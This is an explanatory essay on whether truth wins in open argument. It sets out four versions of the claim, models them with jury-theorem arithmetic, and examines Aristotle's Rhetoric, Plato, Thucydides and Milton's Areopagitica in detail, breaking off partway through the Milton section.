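# Does truth win in open argument? The claim from Aristotle to the marketplace of ideas, and its critics

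## What does it mean to say that truth prevails in open argument?

The belief that truth prevails in open argument is among the oldest grounds for free speech. The idea is that the true side tends to win when every side may speak and answer, and no authority has settled the outcome beforehand. American judges and lawyers know it as the marketplace of ideas, where they expect truth to emerge as ideas compete for acceptance. Schauer (2009), in *Facts and the First Amendment*, described the belief as a fixture of free speech rhetoric since 1644, with scant evidence behind it. That judgment is hard to assess without knowing which belief is meant, because "truth prevails" has at least four meanings, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

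### One dispute before a jury

Suppose an innocent man is on trial for burglary. The police found one of his hairs on the floor of the house, and the prosecutor argues that it could not have got there unless he had been inside. The defence lawyer answers that the wind blew it in. (The hair example comes from Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*.) Both sides call witnesses and question each other's, and the twelve jurors vote to acquit. Did truth prevail in this trial?

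The verdict fits the facts, but the jurors may not believe what it implies. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, point out that a vote for a verdict is an action, and that jurors can have various reasons for it, such as a wish to send a message. The standard of proof in criminal law can also make jurors' votes differ from their beliefs, because a juror who thinks the man probably did it, but has a reasonable doubt, must still acquit. So the innocent man could walk free while all twelve jurors falsely believe that he broke in.

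The true side can also win by luck. A jury that tossed a coin would free half of all innocent defendants, but not because they were innocent. If "truth prevails" means more than that the true side won, a defendant's innocence has to improve his chances of acquittal. It might do so by making it easier to find honest witnesses who saw him elsewhere, or harder for the prosecutor to keep a false story consistent under questioning. A *truth advantage* is any feature of an argument's setting that makes the true side more likely to win than an equally skilled false side. In *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, Ho and Schauer (2015) ask much the same question, how far the truth of a proposition explains whether people accept it, and find the support from social science mixed at best.

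All this assumes that the man either broke in or did not, whatever the jury decides. One could instead define truth as whatever wins the competition, but Ho and Schauer note that the marketplace of ideas would then have no empirical implications, since truth could not lose. A testable version of the claim needs a fact that is independent of the verdict. It also needs a judge, meaning whoever decides between the sides, whether a juror, an assembly, a reader or the public.

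### Four claims

The *contest claim* is that truth tends to win the particular exchange in which someone argues for it, such as a trial before one jury on the evidence then available. A trial lawyer who has watched cross-examination expose false stories might believe this, but only of the courts she works in. She might also think that once the witnesses are dead, people will believe whatever makes the best story, that a panel of experts with the power to silence cranks would get more cases right than open court does, and that jurors who reach the correct verdict understand no better than before why it is correct.

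A historian of medicine might hold nearly the opposite view, the *long-run claim* that truth tends to win over generations, whatever happens in one exchange. He has read about many debates that the better orator won regardless of the facts, but he also knows that over a century or two doctors gave up the remedies that killed their patients. He need not give free argument special credit for this, since he may think that even under censorship doctors would have learned the same lesson from their patients' deaths. He also need not think that anyone's understanding improved, because the later doctors may have learned the right answer by rote.

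The long-run claim is the hardest of the four to test. One of the main difficulties for experimenters, according to Ho and Schauer, is that the marketplace of ideas probably evolves over generations, while an experiment captures a single interaction. It is also unclear what would count as truth winning in a whole population. Schauer imagines a society of one hundred people in which twenty hold a true belief, ten hold the opposite false belief and seventy have no opinion. Later, forty hold the true belief, fifty hold the false one and ten have no opinion. The true belief has twice as many adherents as before, but its share of those with an opinion has fallen from two thirds to under half. Anyone who claims that truth is winning or losing therefore has to say which measure they are using.

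The *comparative claim* is that open argument leads to truth more often than suppression by an authority does. If free discussion settled three questions in ten correctly and a censor settled two, the claim would be true, even though truth would not prevail on most questions. The claim would be false if discussion settled eight in ten correctly and the censor nine, although truth would then usually prevail in discussion. Someone who has lived under a censor may well accept only this claim. She thinks crowds are gullible, sees no sign that they improve over the centuries, and finds that public quarrels leave most people more confused than before, but she thinks censors are worse.

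Many modern defenders of free speech have retreated to roughly this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* entry, few scholars still hold that the correct view inevitably wins in open argument. An essay from FIRE, an American free-speech advocacy group, argues that open discussion is more likely than restricted discussion to lead away from error, though its author is highly critical of the marketplace metaphor.

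The strength of the comparative claim depends on what is compared. Goldman and Cox reject an ambitious version, which holds that people will possess more truth in total if market mechanisms alone regulate speech, with no regulation by government or by private bodies outside the market. One can agree with them and still prefer open argument to censorship, because much regulation of speech suppresses no opinion. For example, a court that stops a lawyer from interrupting a witness regulates speech but still lets the lawyer present the case.

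Finally, the *understanding claim* is that people understand a true belief better when they have tested it against error, whichever side wins the argument. Suppose a geography teacher asks her best student to argue that the earth is flat, and he does it so well that the class votes for him. She may still think the lesson was worthwhile, because the pupils who held out for a round earth now know what the evidence is and which objections it answers. She can think this even if she expects the more fluent speaker to win most such contests, now and in a hundred years, and even if she believes that a competent ministry that kept flat-earth books out of schools would spread true beliefs more widely.

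### What the claims depend on

People who disagree about whether truth prevails often have different kinds of argument in mind, such as a seminar, a trial or a shouting match. These differ mainly in the skill of the speakers, the competence of the judge, the rules of the exchange, equality of access and the time available.

Skill comes first because the definition of a truth advantage assumes that both sides argue equally well, and in real disputes they seldom do. Goldman and Cox observe that parties to a lawsuit hire their lawyers, and money can make a significant difference both to how good those lawyers are and to how many hours they spend on the case. When the false side has the better advocate, the true side can win only if the advantage of arguing for the truth is large enough to make up for the difference in skill.

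The judge also has to do better than chance at telling the sides apart, and a person may do so on one kind of question but not on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) entry gives the example of people who are right more often than wrong across guilty-or-innocent questions in general, but wrong more often than right when a lying witness seems honest. A capable liar will try to seem honest in every case.

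Rules determine what the judge hears and what he may do with it. In most legal systems, jurors may use only evidence that the parties present in the courtroom and the court admits. Some rules deliberately allow truth to lose. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, for example, frees some guilty people to protect innocent ones, and few lawyers regard that as a defect.

Equal access requires more than permission to speak. The burglary defendant may say what he likes in court, but that does him little good if the police hold a photograph of the open window and his lawyer never learns of it. Each side is supposed to obtain evidence from the other through a procedure called discovery, but Goldman and Cox mention that crucial evidence stays hidden when discovery works badly. Outside a courtroom, the corresponding question is who can get a hearing at all.

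The outcome can also depend on time. A jury votes when the trial ends. If the laboratory test that would clear the man takes another year, he loses, and only a later court can correct the verdict. More time helps him if evidence keeps coming in and someone is still willing to look at it, but it can also hurt him, since witnesses forget.

### How a small advantage accumulates

Suppose the conditions are fairly good but not perfect, so that truth wins a single exchange with probability 0.55. People argue the same question 101 times, each time before a different judge, and no outcome affects any other. How likely is truth to win a majority, at least 51 of the 101?

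The number of wins follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that truth wins a majority is the sum of C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) for k from 51 to 101, or about 0.84. Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k exchanges out of 101. Roughly, this is because truth wins 55.55 exchanges on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It loses the majority only when the result falls about one standard deviation or more below the average, which happens roughly one time in six. If truth instead wins each exchange with probability 0.45, it wins the majority only about 16% of the time.

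| Number of independent exchanges | Truth wins the majority, at 0.55 each | Truth wins the majority, at 0.45 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The mathematics is that of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. Each vote is like a toss of the same coin, biased towards the truth, so with enough tosses the majority will almost certainly land on the true side.

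This result depends mostly on independence, the assumption that real judges are least likely to meet. In the extreme case, all 101 judges share one prejudice that settles every decision the same way. The other hundred rulings then match the first, and truth wins the majority with probability 0.55, the same as in a single exchange.

Suppose, in a milder case, that all the judges see the same evidence, which favours the true side in 60% of disputes and the false side in the rest, and that each judge reads it correctly three times in four. A single judge reaches the truth with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, the same figure as before. A majority of 101 will almost certainly read the evidence correctly, and so will reach the truth only when the evidence favours it, which is 60% of the time. Even a million judges would do no better. Dietrich and List prove more generally that as a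 jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. Additional jurors can correct one another's misreadings but not misleading evidence that they all share.

Even with secret ballots, voters who have never met can make the same mistakes because they share a language, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a jury. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, learning the first ten would not change what you expected of the eleventh.

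A good advocate for the false side could also easily lower the figure of 0.55, which amounts to odds of 11 to 9 in favour of truth. If the advocate halves those odds, truth wins a single exchange about 38% of the time and a majority of 101 exchanges less than 1% of the time. Even at 0.55, a person who hears only one of the 101 exchanges and believes whoever won it ends up with the truth 55% of the time, however many others take place. The contest claim therefore does not by itself yield the long-run claim, which also requires past results to reach later judges through something like records, textbooks or precedents.

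The example shows how a small advantage can accumulate, but not that one exists. The calculation works equally well with 0.45, and only evidence about how people argue and judge can establish which figure is more accurate.

### The main texts in order

- Fourth century BC: Aristotle writes in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and what is just are naturally stronger than their opposites.
- 1644: John Milton publishes *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet against the licensing of books, and asks who ever knew truth to lose a free and open encounter.
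- 1859: John Stuart Mill defends the liberty of thought and discussion in the second chapter of *On Liberty*.
- 1919: Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in *Abrams v. United States*, calls the competition of the market the best test of truth.
- 2018: Researchers at OpenAI propose AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

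## Why did Aristotle think truth and justice are naturally stronger?

In the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on public speaking, Aristotle wrote that the true and the just are naturally stronger than their opposites. This contradicted some of the best-known writing of the previous hundred years, and his first readers had good reason to doubt that truth does well before a crowd. In Athens, where Aristotle had studied under Plato, a single jury could have hundreds of ordinary citizens, and a mass assembly voted on whether to go to war. One of those juries had condemned Plato's teacher, Socrates, to death in 399 BC.

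### Plato and Thucydides on crowds

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking, boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before any assembly for the post of public physician, the assembly would choose the orator. Socrates gets him to admit that this works only on people who know nothing about medicine, and that a speaker who is just as ignorant can persuade them better than a doctor can.

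*Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching* (Dow, 2024) quotes an exchange in which Socrates distinguishes persuasion that gives the listener knowledge from persuasion that only leaves him convinced. Gorgias agrees with him that an orator in court only convinces his listeners, since nobody could teach so large a gathering about such important matters in a short time.

Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates predicts that if he is ever tried, it will be like a pastry cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook gives them sweets. If the doctor replied that he did it all for their health, Socrates expects that the children would shout him down. The cook can win without lying about what the doctor did, because the jurors do not understand how pain now can bring health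 later, and the doctor cannot explain it to them in one speech.

Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, recorded a different complaint. In 427 BC the Athenians voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted against them, and then reopened the question the next day. Diodotus, who spoke against the killing, said that Athenians had grown so suspicious of speakers' motives that they distrusted good advice given openly as much as bad. He said a speaker had to lie to be believed, whether his advice was the best or the worst.

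Diodotus thinks his listeners are, if anything, too clever, unlike the ignorant children. They discount what every speaker tells them, so an honest speaker gains nothing by his honesty. Diodotus narrowly won the vote with a speech that set justice aside and argued that the massacre would not serve Athens's interests. It is hard to say whether truth prevailed, because he had just said that good advisers must lie and may not have believed his own argument.

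### Three passages in one chapter

Aristotle answers in three short passages in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*. Scholars cite them by the page, column and line of a nineteenth-century edition of the Greek text, so 1355a14 means page 1355, first column, line 14.

At 1355a14–18 Aristotle argues that the best orator will be someone trained in dialectic, the discipline of arguing for and against a thesis. His reason is that a single ability lets us see both what is true and what resembles the truth. He adds that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, reads this as a reply to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates argues that an expert speaker must know the truth about his subject. If Aristotle is right, the orator needs only plausible starting points and the ability to reason well from them.

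By itself, this claim is about people, not arguments. Someone can usually arrive at the truth and still be wrong about most disputed questions. Suppose an Athenian has opinions on 1,000 questions and is right about 900. Nobody disputes 950 of the questions, such as where the harbour is, and he is right about 890 of those. He is then right about only 10 of the 50 disputed questions. Aristotle recognises that public speeches deal with uncertain matters, since he says that nobody wastes time deliberating about things that could not be otherwise. We therefore can't infer much from a person's overall record about how he will vote after hearing two speeches on a disputed question.

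The best-known passage, at 1355a21–24, opens a list of reasons why rhetoric is useful. In W. Rhys Roberts's translation, true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers are to blame. The Greek adjective that Roberts translates as "prevail", *kreittō*, means "stronger" or "superior", and a case can be superior and still lose.

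Aristotle uses the same expression in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that the right hand is naturally stronger, although anyone could become ambidextrous. This passage is probably the best guide to what he means by "naturally". The right hand is stronger in most people if nothing interferes, but a left hand with years of practice can beat an untrained right hand. The comparison also explains why he thinks the strength of truth makes rhetoric useful rather than unnecessary. People with a true case have an advantage, but they will waste it if they do not learn to speak persuasively.

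Aristotle writes, roughly, that when a verdict is wrong, the defeat must come "through *autôn*", and that this deserves censure. Whom he blames depends on whether the word begins with a rough or a smooth breathing. Greek writers of his time did not mark breathings, so editors have to choose. With a rough breathing, which stands for an *h* sound, the word means "themselves", and the losers have brought the defeat on themselves. Roberts reads it this way and supplies the word "speakers". With a smooth breathing it means "them", and Aristotle may be saying only that the true and the just have lost to their opposites. Thorp (2012), in *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy*, complains that Cope (1877) and William Grimaldi (1980), who wrote the two fullest commentaries on the line, mostly discuss this choice and say little about the claim itself.

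Even so, the breathing affects the claim. If wrong verdicts are always the advocates' fault, then truth never loses when someone argues for it competently. This is a much stronger claim than that truth tends to win, and it is hard to refute because one can blame any defeat on poor arguments by the losing side. Testing it would require measuring the advocates' skill without looking at the result. The stronger claim also conflicts with Aristotle's remark about a page earlier that friendship, hatred and self-interest often keep jurors from seeing the truth clearly, since a jury that hates the defendant may convict him however well he speaks.

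The conflict disappears with the smooth breathing. A wrong verdict is then a disgrace, but the fault may lie with the jurors, or with a city that lets litigants play on the jurors' feelings. The rough breathing better fits the passage's point that people with a just case should learn rhetoric. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Christof Rapp also reads Aristotle as blaming people who defend what is true and just but fail to speak persuasively. He suggests that Aristotle may have been addressing fellow philosophers who thought public speaking beneath them.

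The third passage, at 1355a36–38, comes just after Aristotle advises orators to learn to argue both sides of a question, so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He warns them not to persuade people of what is wrong. He then denies that an orator can argue either side equally well, because the facts do not favour both sides equally, and things that are true and better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

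A speaker can have one of these advantages without the other. A true case may be easier to prove because there is more evidence for it. If a man accused of burglary spent the evening at a friend's house, the friend can testify, and so can the neighbours who saw him arrive. The prosecutor has to rely on evidence that happens to point to the man. But a case that is easy to prove may still be hard to believe. The doctor in Plato's example could prove to other doctors that his treatments work, but he would still lose before the children.

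Some scholars have found the passage embarrassing. Thorp thinks that Médéric Dufour, who translated the *Rhetoric* into French, weakened the claim to say only that true things are easier to put into syllogisms, arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises. Thorp names only four commentators who saw how much Aristotle was claiming. He argues that if truth has the advantage, people who do not yet know the truth could hold a debate to find it. This would answer Plato's demand that speakers know the truth before they try to persuade anyone.

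### Shared beliefs as a source of truth

Aristotle does not explain why true things should be easier to prove and believe. According to Thorp, the only real attempt at an explanation before his own came from Larry Arnhart, who wrote a commentary on the *Rhetoric* in 1981. Arnhart's explanation starts from *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, which Aristotle defines as those that everyone, most people, or the wise accept. An orator has to argue from opinions that his audience already holds. If those opinions are mostly true and he reasons well from them, his conclusions will mostly be true. A speaker who defends something false is at a disadvantage, because he must either find one of the audience's few false beliefs or make a mistake in his reasoning and hope that nobody notices.

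Two other passages in Aristotle show the same confidence in what people believe. In the second book of the *Metaphysics* he compares truth to a door that nobody can miss. He says that each person adds little or nothing to our knowledge, but that together people gather a good deal. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that everyone has something of his own to contribute to the truth, and that inquiry should start from what people say truly but unclearly and work towards stating it clearly.

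These passages support the claim about speeches less than they seem to, because they describe inquirers who collect many people's opinions and correct them over time. That is closer to the long-run claim than to the contest claim. Aristotle also qualifies the image of the door by saying that we can hit the door as a whole and still miss the part we are aiming at. A jury has to hit a particular part, because it decides a specific case. Jurors may all know that people steal when they need money and that friends sometimes lie for each other, without knowing whether the defendant stole or whether his friend is lying.

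Which opinions an orator uses also matters. Reputable opinions include those of the wise, and an educated listener might accept a doctor's view of a disease because doctors hold it. But a speaker addressing a crowd has to use what the crowd believes. Dow describes how Aristotle, in his *Topics*, recommends listing opinions by who holds them, so that a speaker can argue with ordinary people from their own beliefs. On a technical subject, a speaker addressing a crowd may have to do without the reputable opinions most likely to be true.

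Scholars disagree about whether *endoxa* are likely to be true. Robin Smith, who translated part of the *Topics*, takes them to be simply things that people think. Dow holds that if an opinion is reputable, that is some reason to accept it. If Smith is right, Arnhart's explanation needs a separate argument that people's opinions are mostly true. Aristotle doesn't give one in the *Rhetoric*, where he only asserts that human beings usually arrive at the truth.

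Suppose nonetheless that 90% of what an audience believes is true. If an argument uses two of these beliefs as premises, chosen independently, the chance that both are true is 81%. With seven premises, the chance that all are true falls to about 48%. This is a reason to prefer short arguments, as Aristotle does, though his own reason is that untrained listeners cannot follow long ones. He recommends that orators use the *enthymeme*, a rhetorical argument that has few premises and often leaves out the obvious ones. To show that an athlete has won a crown, for example, an orator need only say that he won at Olympia, because everyone knows the prize is a crown.

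Dow adds that people who reason well from mostly true beliefs are likely to make their beliefs more coherent, and so end up with a larger share of true ones. He admits that this depends on the optimistic assumption that most of their beliefs are true. Reasoning well from false beliefs may only produce more false beliefs, and it is doubtful that this leaves an audience better off than not reasoning at all. An unscrupulous speaker can also exploit people's false beliefs. According to Dow, Aristotle readily accepts this because he thinks an opposing speaker can generally draw more and better arguments from the same set of beliefs.

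### From the likely truth to the truth

Thorp offers three reasons of his own, the first being that Aristotle is thinking of debates. In the assembly and the courts, opposing speakers criticise each other, and Thorp thinks that listeners learn more from this and so probably get nearer the truth. Aristotle's third kind of speech, for ceremonies such as funerals, usually has no opponent, and Thorp doubts that it discovers truth in the same way.

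Criticism helps in some cases. A witness who says he recognised a burglar by moonlight is much less convincing once the other side shows that there was no moon. But learning more about a question does not always bring people nearer the truth, since what they learn may be misleading. Plato's doctor loses even though he has a chance to answer his opponent.

Thorp's second consideration is what the debates are about. The assembly decides what to do, and the courts, in Thorp's view, mostly make moral judgments. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ethics and practical deliberation do not allow the precision of mathematics, and that only a boor would demand it. No rule or calculation can settle whether Athens should spend public money on a temple, for example, so a debate is not at fault for failing to settle it with certainty.

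This may lower the standard for a good debate, but it does not show that truth has an advantage in one. It also fits the courts less well than Thorp suggests. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a litigant should only show whether the alleged event happened, and that the judge should decide for himself whether it was unjust if the law has not already done so. Whether a man struck his neighbour has a definite answer, even if the jurors cannot find it.

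The third consideration, and the most important for Thorp, is Aristotle's idea of likelihood. In the passage about people's natural capacity for truth, Aristotle describes the probable as what is "like the true". Thorp concludes that a debate has a good chance of producing a clear verdict about what seems true, and that in ethics and politics we have to act on what seems true because we have no independent access to the truth.

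Thorp then suggests that Aristotle may have made a further inference, perhaps without noticing it, from "a rhetorical debate will discover the likely truth" to "a rhetorical debate will likely discover the truth". He leaves it to his audience to decide whether the inference is good.

If "likely" means that the evidence really favours one side, then a debate that discovers what is likely is also likely to discover the truth. For example, there might be 100 lawsuits where the evidence makes one side 70% likely to be right. If debate always shows the jurors which side that is, and they vote for it, they will be right in about 70 cases.

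Thorp's argument establishes only that debate will show what *seems* likely to the audience. If the jurors pick the less likely side in 40 of the 100 cases, they will be right about 54 times, because 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54. If they pick it in 60 cases, they will be right only about 46 times, so the true side will lose more often than it wins.

Aristotle knew that speakers could make a claim seem likely whether or not it was true. In the second book of the *Rhetoric* he describes a standard trick that Greek pleaders used against a charge of assault. A weak defendant says he was unlikely to attack anyone because he is weak, while a strong one says he was unlikely to do it because he knew everyone would suspect him. Every defendant, guilty or innocent, can use one of these arguments, so its success has nothing to do with the truth. Aristotle condemns the strong man's version as a false likelihood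 that has no place outside rhetoric and contentious argument.

The inference Thorp describes therefore depends on whether debate makes people better judges of what is likely. An alert opponent could expose the strong man's trick by pointing out that it would excuse every strong man who hit anyone. Experiments on persuasion can help show whether opponents do this often enough to matter, but an analysis of the word "likely" cannot.

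### What Aristotle conceded

Aristotle thought that jurors in the lawcourts judged badly because they were deciding other people's affairs. They listen for their own pleasure, he writes, and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He had more faith in the political assembly, where people decide about their own interests and so have a reason to guard against irrelevance.

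This is a sensible point about incentives, but it doesn't fully support Aristotle's claim. The Athenians who voted to kill the men of Mytilene were deciding about their own empire, and they changed their minds in a day. Caring about the outcome may make people pay attention, but it can also make them angry or frightened. Rapp points out that in the *Politics* Aristotle describes popular leaders who used a certain style of rhetoric to overthrow democracies.

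His remedy is to restrict what speakers can say. He praises the Areopagus, an old and respected Athenian court, for forbidding litigants to speak about anything but the issue. He says that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He also wants the laws to leave judges as little as possible to decide. He argues that a few sensible lawgivers are easier to find than many sensible jurors, and that lawgivers have more time and do not know whom their decisions will help or hurt. But lawgivers cannot foresee whether a particular man will commit a particular crime, so judges must decide questions of fact.

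Aristotle therefore gives little support to the claim that open argument always does better than authority. On general questions of what is just, he often preferred the considered judgment of a few lawgivers to a jury's decision after two speeches. But his restrictions still let both sides argue their case. A litigant before the Areopagus could answer any argument about the issue, and a ban on irrelevant appeals to pity might well help an innocent defendant whose accuser cries more convincingly.

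Even with rules of relevance, an expert may fail to persuade. Immediately after saying that truth is naturally stronger, Aristotle concedes that even the most exact knowledge will not make it easy to persuade some audiences. Some people cannot be taught, so a speaker must use notions that everybody shares. Dow explains that teaching fails in public because a student accepts the first principles of a subject partly out of trust that the teacher knows them, while an audience in a political dispute has no reason to trust a speaker in that way. Rapp similarly suggests that people in a partisan dispute will not learn from an opponent who might be deceiving them. Diodotus described a similar difficulty.

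Under these conditions, the true side can win only if some argument leads from what the audience already believes to the true conclusion. Sometimes one does. A doctor who cannot teach physiology to an assembly can ask whether anyone has seen a man die because he refused to have a wound treated. But such an argument may not exist, or it may be longer and harder to follow than the argument for a false conclusion. The children in Plato's example believe that people who hurt them are bad and that people who give them sweets are good, and the cook's conclusion follows directly from those beliefs.

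Aristotle also recognised that speakers persuade by means other than argument. He writes that a speaker's character, as shown in the speech, may almost be called his most effective means of persuasion. He spends ten chapters of the second book on particular emotions and how to arouse or calm them. In the third book he turns to delivery, the use of the voice, which he says matters because of the poor quality of the audience. If honest people usually sound honest, trust in a speaker's character will help the true side. But a liar can practise sounding honest, and being right does not give a speaker a more powerful voice.

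Bad arguments persuade people too. Aristotle devotes a chapter to apparent enthymemes, arguments that seem to support their conclusions but do not. He says that rhetoric covers both the real and the apparent means of persuasion, and in places he seems to recommend using the apparent ones. Orators have to know these fallacies to expose them, but that knowledge also enables them to use the fallacies themselves.

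Even a good argument can lead to a false conclusion. In his advice on speeches of praise, Aristotle tells the speaker to present a person's accidental good deeds as deliberate. Dow gives the example of Helen, whom a speaker praises for compassion because she often visits sick people in hospital. The speaker knows that on several of those visits she had come to collect debts and only happened to find the debtors ill. Repeated hospital visits are good grounds for thinking someone compassionate, so the audience reasons well if it believes the speaker, even though his conclusion may be false.

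Aristotle gives this advice for ceremonial speeches, where usually nobody replies. If Helen were on trial, an opponent could call one of her debtors as a witness. The example therefore supports Thorp's suggestion that any advantage truth has comes from debate. But the opponent would have to know about the debts, and in many disputes only the person who wants to hide the damaging fact knows it.

### Does argument persuade best?

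Aristotle makes so many concessions that one may wonder whether he kept to his opening claim. According to Thorp, Robert Wardy's essay "Mighty is the truth and it shall prevail?" focuses less on what might justify the claim than on whether Aristotle's later treatment of rhetorical method is consistent with it. Other scholars have found the whole first chapter at odds with the rest of the treatise, because Aristotle begins by attacking writers who teach orators to stir up pity and anger but later gives extensive instructions on the emotions himself. Dow reports that some interpreters regard this as a deliberate exploration of opposing views and others as incoherence.

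Strictly speaking, the later advice doesn't contradict the claim that truth and justice are naturally stronger. A boxing coach can consistently say that taller fighters have an advantage and teach short ones how to beat them. But each effective technique that works equally well for truth and falsehood makes truth's advantage matter less to the result. If a trained voice wins more votes than a sound argument does, the side with better arguments will often lose to one with a better speaker.

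So the crucial question is how much argument matters compared with everything else, and scholars disagree about Aristotle's answer. Their dispute centres on one line, 1355a5–6, which Roberts translates as "we are most fully persuaded when we consider a thing to have been demonstrated". On Rapp's reading, the line is about effectiveness, and Aristotle put argument at the centre of rhetoric because nothing changes minds as well as an apparent proof.

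Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, thinks Aristotle is talking about the quality of the grounds for a belief. People take their beliefs to be most secure when they think someone has demonstrated them, though they can be just as convinced, or more so, by a speaker who merely seems trustworthy. An orator who wins by misleading the jury hasn't shown that he deserved to win. On Dow's reading, Aristotle put argument at the centre because it gives listeners the best grounds for conviction, and a city needs speakers who help its citizens judge well.

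Dow argues for his reading by questioning whether proofs are the most effective way to persuade people. He adds that Aristotle seems not to have believed they are, since Aristotle says that exact knowledge fails to persuade some audiences and, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that people with mere opinions can be as convinced as people who know.

The second reason is that Rapp's reading makes Aristotle's inference a bad one. Aristotle concludes from the line in question that every *pistis*, the Greek word for what an orator offers to produce conviction, is a kind of demonstration. Even if demonstrations persuaded better than anything else, it would not follow that everything that persuades is a kind of demonstration. The inference makes more sense if a *pistis* is a proper ground for conviction, as Dow holds. A demonstration is the best ground because it gives good reasons, and anything that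 counts as a ground must do that to some degree.

Dow's last reason concerns Aristotle's statement, a line or two later, that the enthymeme is the most *kurios* of these grounds. The word can mean "most powerful", and it clearly does when Aristotle soon afterwards applies it to the speaker's character. Since both cannot be the most powerful, Dow takes Aristotle to mean that the enthymeme is what is most properly called a ground. Rapp's solution, as Dow reports it, is that character may matter most to actual audiences, while argument should matter most in a justified art of rhetoric. Dow objects that this distinction fails if effectiveness with actual audiences is what justifies the art.

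Dow's reading of this line is more convincing, mainly because Rapp's commits Aristotle to a generalisation that Aristotle contradicts elsewhere. But of the two, only Rapp's reading supports the contest claim. If the true side usually has the better arguments, and arguments persuade better than anything else, then the true side will usually win. On Dow's reading, Aristotle can hold that the true side usually has the better arguments and still expect it to lose often, because a more attractive speaker on the false side may persuade more people with worse arguments.

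Aristotle also calls true things easier to believe, which sounds like a prediction about audiences whatever he meant at 1355a5–6, but he may mean only that true things give a reasonable listener more to go on. The Greek word is a form of *pithanon*, "persuasive", and Dow argues that a nearby use of the same word must mean something like "persuasive by reason". If it has that meaning here too, Aristotle is not claiming that listeners in general will accept true things.

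Dow accepts that Aristotle expected good rhetoric to move people towards the truth. On his reading, Aristotle thought the available evidence usually supports true judgments better than false ones, so speakers who offer proper grounds will, on the whole, lead citizens to judge correctly. But on this reading Aristotle does not count irrelevant appeals as rhetoric at all. The success of rhetoric in this restricted sense therefore does not show that truth tends to win debates in which speakers also use slander, flattery and a good voice.

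This leaves a conditional claim that truth tends to win arguments when people argue for it competently and the judges decide on the grounds presented to them. Aristotle could reasonably expect truth to win in a court like the Areopagus, at least on questions where the evidence was not misleading. But by his own account, most Athenian juries did not decide on the grounds presented to them.

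## What did Milton claim for truth, and how did the claim spread?

In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton asked Parliament to stop licensing books before publication. He named this defence of a free press after the Areopagus, the court that Aristotle praised for keeping litigants to the point. He wrote it as a speech but never delivered it. Defenders of free speech still quote its line about truth and falsehood in open combat.

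The title *Areopagitica* is a strange choice. Leonard explains in *The Value of Milton* that it alludes to a work of 355 BC in which the Athenian orator Isocrates urged his city to return to the strict values of its old court, the Areopagus. Milton mentions, without complaint, that the judges of this court ordered the burning of books by Protagoras, who had written that he did not know whether there were gods. Leonard points out that Isocrates also trusted good habits more than written laws, which is closer to Milton's view. Still, the title does not suggest that Milton opposed all suppression of books.

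### The Licensing Order of 1643

Under Charles I, government censors had to approve a text before anyone could legally print it. This system collapsed after 1640, as Parliament and the king moved towards civil war. As a result, publishers' output rose from 848 items in 1640 to 3,666 in 1642 (Dobranski 2012, *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica*).

Parliament brought licensing back in June 1643. British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* shows that nobody could print, bind or sell a book or pamphlet until one of Parliament's licensers had approved it. The publisher also had to enter it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the guild that ran the book trade. Officers could destroy unlicensed presses, arrest authors and printers, and break down doors if anyone resisted. British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* lists twelve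 licensers for books of divinity alone, while the guild's clerk licensed small pamphlets.

Milton had a personal interest in licensing. He had published an unlicensed defence of divorce, and in August 1644 a preacher urged both Houses of Parliament to have it publicly destroyed. The Stationers complained about the book later that month, and the Commons ordered a search for its author. *Areopagitica* came out in November, also without a licence, and does not mention divorce. According to Dobranski, the government never enforced the licensing order strictly. Publishers registered only 20% of the books and pamphlets of 1644.

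Milton attacked only the order's licensing clause. He left alone the clauses that protected publishers' rights in their books and provided for the guild's poor. He was content with an earlier rule, from January 1642, which he summarised as requiring that at least the printer's name be registered for every book. Dobranski notes that Milton calls this the order "next before" the one he opposes, passing over two harsher ones that came in between.

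### Why readers need bad books

Milton first traces licensing to the Catholic Inquisition, an origin he expected to embarrass a Protestant parliament. He then considers how bad books affect their readers. He argues that since the fall of Adam, people know good only by knowing evil, so nobody can choose good without some idea of what evil offers. "That which purifies us is trial," he writes, "and trial is by what is contrary." He gives little credit for good behavior to someone who has never met a tempting argument for vice.

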